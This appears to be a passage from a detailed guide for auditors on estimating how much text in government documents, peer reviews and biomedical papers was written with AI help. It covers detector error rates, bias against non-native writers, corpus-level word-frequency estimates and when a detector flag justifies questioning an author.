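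Suvanto and colleagues trained their detector only on text from recent models, so it may have missed much of the AI text from 2023. If it caught 20% of the statements containing AI text in 2023 and all of them in 2026, the true prevalence would have been about 12% in 2023 and 13% in 2026. That assumption is extreme, and AI use very likely did grow over those years. Still, the study is better evidence that AI text was common in 2026 than of how quickly it became common.

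Raising the threshold for UK paragraphs from a score of 5 to 8 brought the 2021 false positive rate close to zero, and the detector could still classify about 90% of the statements. An auditor who wants to question individual authors should use a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss more cases. A threshold chosen for its results on the 2021 texts will probably perform a little worse on new ones, so an office that builds its own detector should choose the threshold on half of its old files and measure the error rate on the other half.

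### US and Chinese government documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese government-related sources. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021. Pangram estimates how much of each document is AI-generated, and they averaged these estimates for each source and year. An average of 10% could mean that one document in ten is entirely AI-generated or that every document is one-tenth AI-generated, so their figures are not comparable with the parliamentary ones.

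Four of the ten sources had a statistically significant score in 2026:

| Source | Average AI share in 2026 | 95% interval | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* commentary (Chinese military newspaper) | 14% | 9% to 21% | 100 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (internet regulator) | 13% | 7% to 19% | 100 |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 11% | 2% to 21% | 42 |
| *Military Review* (US Army journal) | 10% | 4% to 17% | 35 |

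Here "significant" means that the interval excludes zero. This is a weak test, because the method produces such an interval once about four documents in the sample contain any flagged text, whether or not the flags are correct. The comparison with 2021 is more persuasive. Three of the four sources scored about 0% that year and the internet regulator scored 1%, so false flags probably do not explain the 2026 scores unless the false positive rate has risen since.

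The sources without a significant score may still contain AI text. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy scored 0% in 2026, but the sample included only five of its documents. By the discovery-sampling formula from the Victorian case, a sample of five would contain no AI text about 5% of the time even if 45% of the office's documents contained some. DARPA, the US military's research agency, scored 8% on 13 documents, with an interval from 0% to 20%.

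Pangram, the company that makes the detector, helped fund the study. The researchers chose its product because independent tests rated it highly, but they did not check the results with a second detector. They also note little independent evidence of how well it works in Chinese. They recommend using the scores to decide which sources to examine more closely and warn against confident claims about single documents. An auditor with ten departments and a limited budget could use such a detector in the same way.

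### What a wrong flag costs

Australian Catholic University's experience shows the risk of acting on individual flags. The university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). It called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents seen by the reporter indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

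A final-year nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is part of why she missed out on a graduate job. Another student, training as a paramedic, supplied dozens of pages of evidence in response to a report that marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. Staff asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems with it.

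A quarter of 6,000 would be about 1,500 dismissed cases, but this is not a count of false flags. It includes cases unrelated to AI. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI, and some of the others may have been innocent but unable to prove it.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The university said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals were about AI, then even if the university upheld all of the other 10%, confirmed AI breaches would also amount to only about 10% of referrals, or one in nine of the AI referrals. Either the 90% figure is much too high, or most AI referrals ended without a confirmed AI breach.

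Accusations harm the people accused, but that harm is poorly measured. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a comparison of 22 students who had been through a misconduct investigation with more than 1,000 who had not. The study cannot reliably estimate the harm of a false accusation because it included only 22 investigated students and did not separate the guilty from the innocent.

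### How accurate current detectors are

Commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated much less often than they used to. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, product reviews and résumés. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known writers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, ran a smaller test on 200 human texts. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT's release.

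| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Upper 95% limit for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 1,992 | about 14 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero | 495 | 0 each | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 495 | 19 | 6% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 | 0 each | 1.5% |

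Free detectors can be far worse. The one that Jabarian and Imas tested wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on the type of text, even with the best threshold for each type.

Sensitivity varies more than the false positive rate does. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors caught at least 99% of AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI model had first read five passages by one author and imitated their style. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of AI text, depending on the AI model. A detector with a low false positive rate is therefore fairly safe to use on individuals, but an auditor who reports its flag rate as the prevalence of AI text could greatly underestimate it.

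Running several detectors does not solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of about 1%, and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. The combination caught almost all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags but can also discard correct ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human. An auditor who required both detectors to agree would have dropped more than a fifth of the flags without knowing how many of those were false.

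Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate, for example 0.5%, and then adjusting the detector's threshold to meet it. That order suits an audit, because the organisation has to decide before it sees the results how many innocent people it is willing to question. None of these tests used letters from a benefits office, so such an office would need to set the threshold with its own old files.

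### Whether detectors are biased against non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, also a chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, compared with about 5% of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, probably because many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

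The bias against non-native writers has shrunk but has not disappeared. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the American ones. It showed no consistent bias in Czech, where it flagged about 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native writers.

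The strongest evidence against a large bias in a current detector comes from admissions essays, a setting much closer to an office. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost nothing from the three admission rounds before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that false flags were more common for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used AI. Because it flagged so few of the earlier essays, false flags are very unlikely to explain more than a small part of that 56%.

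The choice of detector matters a great deal here. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study shows that some detectors are unusable on this kind of text, but it had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether false positive rates differ between native and non-native writers.

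Length probably matters too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many office letters are shorter than that, so an employer with many non-native speakers should measure the false positive rate for them separately rather than rely on an average for all staff. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

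### When a flag justifies an inquiry

An auditor can estimate how far to trust a flag by dividing the flag rate on old files by the flag rate on recent files. If the false positive rate has not changed, the result is the largest share of recent flags that can be false. For UK paragraph flags, this limit fell from 53% (2.35 / 4.44) in 2023 to 15% (2.35 / 15.45) in 2026. The calculation doesn't require the detector's sensitivity.

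A reasonable rule has three levels:

- If more than half of the flags could be false, the auditor should not investigate individual files. An estimate for the whole body of text may still be possible, as in the peer reviews discussed next.
- If between 10% and half could be false, the auditor should check records such as web logs and earlier drafts, and should contact the author only if those records also point to AI use.
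- If less than 10% could be false, the auditor can ask the author directly how they wrote the document.

The 10% limit is a judgement. It means accepting that up to one in ten of the people questioned has done nothing wrong, which may be tolerable for a short, neutral question but is far too many for a disciplinary charge. A flag should never be the only evidence for a charge, whatever the percentage.

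The auditor should also allow for chance when estimating the false positive rate from old files. Suppose the benefits office runs a detector on 1,000 letters from before November 2022 and it flags none. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the office can check records once the detector flags 0.6% of recent letters, and can question authors once it flags 3%. If the office had tested only 100 old letters, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and the detector would have to flag 30% of recent letters before the office could question anyone.

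Checking records can make a weak flag useful. About 48 in 100 flags on the UK statements of 2023 were correct. Suppose that logs record a visit to an AI service shortly before the author saved the document in 60% of cases with AI text and 5% of cases without it. Among 100 flagged statements, about 29 of the 48 correct flags and 3 of the 52 false ones would then have a matching visit. Only about 8% of the flags with a visit would be false, which is low enough to justify questioning the author.

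The rule applies to a flag on a randomly chosen file, and a person who writes many documents needs more protection. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a caseworker who writes 400 letters a year without AI can expect two false flags, and has an 87% chance of at least one. If the errors were independent, only about one such caseworker in 220 would get seven or more. But the errors often aren't independent, because a caseworker whose natural style resembles AI text may trigger the detector repeatedly. Before treating repeated flags as evidence, the auditor should run the detector on letters that the same person wrote before ChatGPT.

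## Peer reviews at AI conferences: estimating a share without identifying individual reviews

The parliamentary study ran a detector on every document, counted the flags and left readers to correct the count. An auditor who only wants to know how much AI text there is doesn't need to flag documents. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) counted how often certain words appeared in thousands of peer reviews, which are researchers' reports on papers that others have submitted to a conference or journal. They used these counts to work out what share of the sentences AI had probably written. This corpus-level estimate covers the whole body of text without identifying the affected documents.

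### How the estimate works

The method needs two reference collections of reviews. For human writing, Liang and colleagues used 40,132 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 meetings of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, all from before ChatGPT. For AI writing, they had GPT-4 review research papers using the conference's instructions to reviewers. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in each collection, leaving out technical terms, which gave a human pattern of word use, P, and an AI pattern, Q.

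If AI wrote a share α of the sentences in a new body of reviews and people wrote the rest, the word use should follow a mixture of the two patterns:

(1 − α)P + αQ

An invented example with a single word shows how to find α. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1.0% of human sentences and 5.0% of AI sentences, and an auditor finds it in 1,400 of 100,000 new sentences, or 1.4%. For any α, the expected rate is 1.0% × (1 − α) + 5.0% × α, which simplifies to 1.0% + 4.0% × α. The observed count is most likely when the expected rate equals the observed one, so:

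α = (1.4 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 10%

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from the parliamentary case, but the detector is the word "meticulous", and it is a very bad one. Its sensitivity is 5% and its false positive rate is 1%. People wrote 900 of the 1,400 sentences that contain the word, so an auditor who attributed every such sentence to AI would be wrong almost two times in three. The estimate of 10% is still sound, because the auditor knows how often human sentences contain the word.

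The method needs a lot of text. With 100,000 sentences, chance alone moves the estimate by up to about 1.8 percentage points either way, 95% of the time. With 1,000 sentences, the margin is about 18 points, so if the estimate is 10%, the true share could be anything from zero to 28%.

Liang and colleagues reduced this margin by using all the non-technical adjectives at once. For each sentence x, they multiplied together the probabilities that each adjective would be present or absent, first at the human rates, which gives P(x), and then at the AI rates, which gives Q(x). They then chose the α that makes the whole body of text most likely, which is the value that maximises

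L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Multiplying the probabilities treats the adjectives as independent of each other, which they aren't. The method therefore has to earn trust in tests.

### Tests with a known answer

To test their method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI reviews in known proportions from 0% to 25%. For ICLR 2023, whose reviewers finished before ChatGPT appeared, the method estimated a true share of 10% as 10.5% and a true share of 25% as 23.3%. The largest error was about 1.8 percentage points for the two big machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and 2.4 points for CoRL, a smaller robotics conference.

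The errors matter most near zero. When the true share was 0%, the method estimated 1.6% for ICLR, 1.8% for NeurIPS and 2.4% for CoRL. An auditor who estimated a 2% share for a benefits office would therefore have no good evidence that anyone there uses AI.

The estimate also depends on which words are counted. When Liang and colleagues used adverbs instead of adjectives, they estimated a true share of 25% at ICLR as 19.9%. They also trained a conventional classifier on the same reviews and tried two published detectors. The best of these three had a maximum error of 6.2 points on ICLR reviews, more than three times the error of the word counts. Commercial detectors have improved a good deal since that comparison in 2024.

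### What the first reviews after ChatGPT contained

| Reviews | Estimate in the last year before ChatGPT | Estimate in the first year after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language technology) | no data | 16.9% |
| *Nature* family journals | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These figures describe reviews from 2023 and are now out of date. The rise at the machine learning conferences is far too large to be explained by the kind of error seen in the tests. At ICLR, "meticulous" became about 35 times as common as before, and "commendable" and "intricate" became about ten times as common. The NeurIPS estimate had stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% for four years before the rise, so ordinary changes in reviewers' vocabulary are unlikely to explain it.

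The 15 *Nature* journals showed no significant change. Their small rise could come from changes in vocabulary or slight AI use, and the method cannot tell the two apart at that level. Machine learning researchers probably took up ChatGPT sooner than other scientists.

The percentages are shares of sentences, so they do not show how many reviews contain AI text. They also do not separate ghostwriting from help with wording. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typos in human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When they reduced each human review to a list of points and had AI expand the list into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text, although a person had made every point. Liang and colleagues do not believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

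They also split the reviews into groups and estimated α for each. AI text was more common in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers rated their own confidence at 2 or below out of 5, and reviews by people who later replied less to the paper's authors. It was less common in reviews that cited other research. By subject, the estimates at ICLR ranged from 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning to 20.9% for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

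A hurried reviewer may both reply less and turn to ChatGPT, so these correlations don't show that AI made reviewers careless. But an auditor can use such a correlation without knowing its cause. If AI text is more common in files that caseworkers closed just before a monthly target, for example, the auditor knows to sample those files more heavily.

### ICLR in 2025 and 2026

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same estimator to single reviews and counted a review as AI-assisted if its α exceeded 15%. By this measure, 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were AI-assisted, almost double the share a year earlier. About 49% of the metareviews, in which a senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, also exceeded the threshold. A single review contains very little text for this method, so some human reviews will have crossed the threshold by chance, and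 the growth is more trustworthy than the share in either year.

Pangram ran its own detector on all the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Among ICLR reviews from 2022, it classified none as fully AI-generated and wrongly detected light AI editing in about one in 1,000. Pangram has an interest in these results, but these low error rates are in line with the independent tests of its detector described earlier. Even if the true error rates were ten times higher, false positives would explain very little of the 21%.

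Pangram's figure does not show how many of those reviews broke a rule, because it covers both disclosed and undisclosed AI use. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes AI-generated reviews as prohibited at ICLR, but the conference's policy allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. A deviation is therefore an AI-written review without a disclosure.

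ICLR (2025) responded on 19 November 2025 that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to look at first. Senior researchers would then check these, and the conference would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist. Reviewers responsible for such reviews could have their own papers rejected. ICLR also asked authors who had received such reviews to report them confidentially, with evidence.

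This cautious policy protects innocent reviewers well, but a reviewer who had AI write the whole review, checked it for errors and disclosed nothing would probably get away with it. ICLR had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, so it could hardly have interviewed everyone whose review looked suspicious. It could, however, have interviewed a random sample of 100 of them and published how many admitted undisclosed use.

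### Why a large body of text reveals what one document cannot

Some limits on detection apply to every possible detector, because they come from the overlap between human and AI writing. The usual measure of that overlap is total variation (TV). For any set of texts, such as all reviews that contain the word "meticulous", an AI text and a human text each have some chance of belonging to the set. TV is the largest difference between those two chances that any set can produce. It is 0 if AI and people produce the same texts with the same probabilities, and 1 if no text could come from both.

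The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags form one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, no detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch more than 11% of AI texts.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding up the limit on sensitivity over all false positive rates gives:

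AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than chance. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a better algorithm can approach this limit but cannot recover information that the text does not contain.

The bound doesn't determine how large TV is. TV must be large for text that AI writes from a simple prompt. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, Pangram caught over 93% of the abstracts from one AI model with almost no false flags, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.93 for that model and that kind of text. TV is presumably tiny for a letter written by a person in which AI has changed six words.

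*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound derived by Sadasivan and colleagues but shows that it loosens when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. As the number of independent texts grows, the total variation distance (TV) between a human-written collection and an AI-written one approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided it is above zero for a single text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

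Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is 0.1, and the best detector flags 45% of human texts and 55% of AI texts. If a set of independent texts all comes from one source, an auditor would need roughly 270 of them to identify the source correctly 95% of the time by counting flags.

An organisation's files are harder to audit because AI probably wrote only some of them. If it wrote 10%, the flag rate rises from 45% to just 46%, and the auditor needs about 27,000 texts, a hundred times as many, to detect the change with the same reliability. ICLR 2024 had 27,992 reviews, each with many sentences, so Liang and colleagues could measure a share that no one could have noticed from a single review.

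Chakraborty and colleagues also show that pooling helps less if the texts depend on each other. A thousand letters built on one template may contain little more information than fifty that caseworkers wrote from scratch.

### How much depends on the AI text used for comparison

The main objection to the estimate concerns Q, the distribution of AI writing. Nobody knows which models or prompts the reviewers used, so Liang and colleagues had to write their own prompts and assume that the output resembled the AI text in real reviews. Schnell argues that AI writing has no single distribution, because the output changes with the model, the prompt and any later editing, and that human writing has none either.

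In the one-word example, suppose the AI that people actually used puts "meticulous" in 3% of its sentences instead of 5%. The same observed rate of 1.4% then gives an α of 0.4 / 2.0, or 20%, so the auditor's estimate of 10% would be half the true share.

Liang and colleagues trained the method on reviews generated with one prompt and tested it on reviews generated with another. For ICLR, it estimated a true share of 10% as 9.9% and a true share of 25% as 22.2%. For CoRL, it estimated a true share of 25% as 21.1%. They also report that a version trained only on text from GPT-3.5, an older model, still worked on text from GPT-4. These results are good evidence for 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT dominated the market, but weaker evidence now. Sharma and colleagues used reference text only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that this may undercount reviews from models such as Claude and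 Gemini. Nakajima and Mizuno's finding that detectors can fail completely on a different generation of models suggests that the undercount could become severe.

In most audits, an error in P would probably do more damage than an error in Q. Like an outdated false positive rate, an error in P can produce a positive α when there is no AI text. An error in Q cannot do this, because α is zero whenever the observed rate equals the human rate. Suppose people have started to use "meticulous" in 1.2% of their own sentences, perhaps because they keep reading it in AI text. An organisation with no AI involvement would then appear to have an α of 0.2 / 4.0, or 5%. The biomedical studies in the next section do without Q by comparing word use with an expected trend, but they still depend on an assumption about how human writing would have changed.

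### Whether AI assistance changed the scores

Word counts cannot show whether AI influenced a decision, but reviews also include scores, which can be compared. Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper across 10,945 ICLR papers that had received both. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers an average of 0.24 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

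AI-assisted reviews were more generous than human ones, mostly to weak papers. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and the difference disappeared for good papers. Weak papers are more likely to be AI-assisted, so AI-assisted reviewers at first appeared to favour AI-assisted papers.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review a sample of papers with no human involved. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Human reviewers who used AI did distinguish good papers from bad, so they were evidently not just copying a score from a chatbot.

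Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Liang and colleagues found that less confident reviewers use AI more, and these reviewers may also be more reluctant to give a harsh score. Only an experiment can separate the effect of AI use on scores from these differences between reviewers.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. The conference also hid phrases in papers to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. From 16,877 papers whose authors accepted limited AI use by reviewers, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers under a complete ban. The average score was 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5% respectively. Reviews written without the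 ban were about 7% longer.

This is strong evidence that the choice of policy made little difference to scores. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of AI involvement, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classified 59% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% without it, a difference of only 22 percentage points. The difference in scores between the policies could plausibly be as large as 0.05 points. If the policy affected scores only through AI involvement, the effect of AI involvement could be as large as 0.05 / 0.22, or about 0.23 points on the six-point scale. Sharma and colleagues found an effect equivalent to about 0.14 points on that scale, so the experiment is consistent with both that effect and no effect.

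### Who had the ideas and who wrote the words

*PeerPrism*, by Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, tests whether detectors respond to the source of a review's ideas or the source of its wording. The researchers started with 674 reviews from OpenReview, the site where ICLR and NeurIPS publish them, and used six AI models to produce about 20,000 more. For some, AI wrote a review from the paper alone. For others, AI extracted the main points of a human review, and a fresh session wrote a new review from those points without seeing the original wording.

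Two of the seven detectors did well on the simple task of separating human reviews from wholly AI ones, with an accuracy of about 90% each. They disagreed almost completely about human ideas in AI wording:

| Type of review | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human wording | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| AI ideas, AI wording | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Human ideas, AI wording | 90.7% | 3.7% |

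Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable a review's wording is to a language model. Anchor compares the review's meaning with that of AI-written reviews of the same paper, so it comes much closer to what an auditor of decisions wants to know. A benefits office could try something similar by having a chatbot assess a sample of closed claims and checking whether the caseworkers' reasons resemble the chatbot's more than they did before 2022.

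The test did not include AI ideas in human wording, the combination that would worry such an office most. Anchor might catch it because it is based on meaning, but nobody knows how often. It might also flag honest caseworkers, because a caseworker and a chatbot applying the same eligibility rules to the same claim should give similar reasons.

### Using the estimate on other documents

An auditor could also apply the mixture calculation to company press releases, customer complaints or job advertisements, given enough old examples to measure P and a realistic way to generate AI versions for Q. The work is mostly counting words, so the auditor can do it on an ordinary computer without sending confidential files to a detector company.

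Each kind of document is hard to interpret for a different reason. A new public relations agency may change the style of every press release at once. Job advertisements repeat the same paragraphs for years, so 10,000 of them may contain far less independent text than 10,000 separately written documents. Customers write the complaints, so AI text in them is not evidence that staff used AI.

The benefits office should set aside some decision letters from before November 2022, mix them with AI versions in known proportions, and see what share the method estimates. If the estimate is 2% when the true share is 0%, the office should treat a later estimate of 3% as close to zero. It should generate the AI versions with the tools its staff are likely to use now, and repeat the test when those tools change.

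Separate estimates for each department can show where to look more closely, as the estimates by subject did at ICLR. They are a bad idea for very small teams, because a team of three produces too little text for a precise figure and its members would reasonably take any figure as an accusation.

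## Biomedical papers: comparing word use with an expected trend

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimated that AI helped write about 89% of the open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) They worked out how often certain words would have appeared if people had kept writing as they did before ChatGPT, and compared this with how often the words did appear. Unlike the mixture estimate for peer reviews, this method needs no examples of AI writing.

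An auditor would call this comparison an analytical procedure. AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, requires auditors using such a procedure to check that the data are reliable, form an expectation precise enough to reveal an error that matters, and decide how large a difference to accept. They must then investigate any larger difference by questioning management and gathering other evidence. These rules are for financial figures, but the same steps work for word counts. The matching international standard may soon change, as IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

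### The marker words and the expected trend

The marker words came from an earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each of 26,657 words, the study projected the 2024 frequency from the 2021 and 2022 frequencies and measured how far the actual frequency exceeded it. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The marker words are the 379 style words with a large excess in 2024. AI models tend to use them, and they fit almost any topic.

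Kobak and colleagues also ran the test for every year from 2013 to 2023 to see how much word use normally changes. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The COVID pandemic caused large excesses, but almost entirely in content words such as "respiratory". A new research topic could explain those excesses, but it could hardly make "delves", "underscores" and "showcasing" all become much more common at once.

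Holzwarth and colleagues applied the list to 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. They kept only English papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. For each word, they found the share of papers that contained it at least once, fitted a straight line to the shares for 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025 to get the expected shares.

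### From a difference in word use to a share of papers

Let q be the observed share of documents that contain a word, p the expected share without AI, and r the share among AI-assisted documents. If β is the proportion of documents that are AI-assisted, the correction from the parliamentary case gives:

β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody can observe r, because nobody knows which documents are AI-assisted. But r cannot exceed 1, since at most every AI-assisted document contains the word. Setting r to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, which gives the smallest β that fits the data:

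β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The share without the word was therefore 50% instead of the expected 67%, which is about a quarter lower. This implies that at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts were AI-assisted.

Earlier estimates were lower mainly because they used only the difference, q − p, which is 17 points for "these". This difference leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. Kobak and colleagues used it to estimate that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were AI-assisted. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) gave a figure of about 12% for 2024 papers across all fields. Gray also deliberately favoured human authors by assuming that each word group's fastest yearly growth from before 2023 had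 continued for two more years. For 2024, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers were AI-assisted.

### Using many words at once

A single word gives a weak bound because many AI-assisted texts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted the documents that contained at least one word from a set. A larger set brings r closer to 1, which tightens the bound. The 200 rarest marker words gave a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, presumably because many AI-assisted abstracts contained none of them.

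A set can also be too large. If 99% of human documents contain a word from the set and the observed share is 99.5%, the formula gives 50%. If the expected share is actually 99.3%, the result drops to 29%. Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 cut-offs for word frequency, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and used the one with the highest bound. At that cut-off, almost every document contained a word from the set, so r was probably close to 1, and they therefore treat the result as an estimate rather than a bound.

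They checked this procedure on 100,000 simulated documents with 500 marker words and known shares of AI text. The estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. This is good evidence that the choice of marker words works when the expected human word frequencies are right. The simulation did not test whether a trend predicts those frequencies correctly, because it took them from simulated human documents instead of projecting them from a trend.

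An auditor should either use a published word list or split the letters in half, as when setting a detector's threshold, then choose the words using one half and test the other.

### What Holzwarth and colleagues found

The estimate for full papers rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. By section, the estimates for December 2025 were:

| Part of the paper | Whole section | Random 255-word extract |
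|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% includes any paper in which AI polished even one paragraph. Its standard error is three percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 83% and 95%, provided human writing stayed on its earlier trend.

Longer texts give authors more chances to use AI and marker words more chances to appear, so the extracts allow a fairer comparison between sections. Authors seem to use AI about twice as often for a discussion passage, where they interpret their findings, as for a methods passage. The real difference may be smaller, because AI may use fewer marker words when it edits a technical description. A benefits office could likewise compare the part of a decision letter that summarises the facts with the part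 that gives the reasons.

The estimates for 2025 range from 28% for first authors based in the UK to 85% for those in South Korea. The estimates for English-speaking countries are sensitive to small changes in the expected share of papers containing a marker word. About 96% of these countries' papers contained one in 2025, and the published estimate of 37% implies an expected share of about 94%. An expected share one percentage point higher or lower would change the estimate to about 25% or 46%, respectively.

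The 89% may also be too high for biomedical papers in general, because PubMed Central's open-access collection is not a random sample of them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that AI text grew faster in journals that publish mostly open-access papers.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a much lower figure for one American journal, *JAMA Network Open*. A detector flagged 11.2% of the journal's publications in March 2025, compared with monthly rates of 0% to 2.2% before AI tools became popular. But the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors disclosed AI use. If 40% is its sensitivity, the correction from the parliamentary case gives a prevalence of 24% to 28%, which is not far below the 39% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for American first authors in 2025.

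### How many letters an office would need

Suppose the benefits office chooses a set of marker words that half its letters would contain without AI and that AI-assisted letters almost always contain. If caseworkers use AI for 10% of letters, the share with a marker word rises to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%, or 55%. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.55, the sample-size formula from the Victorian case gives:

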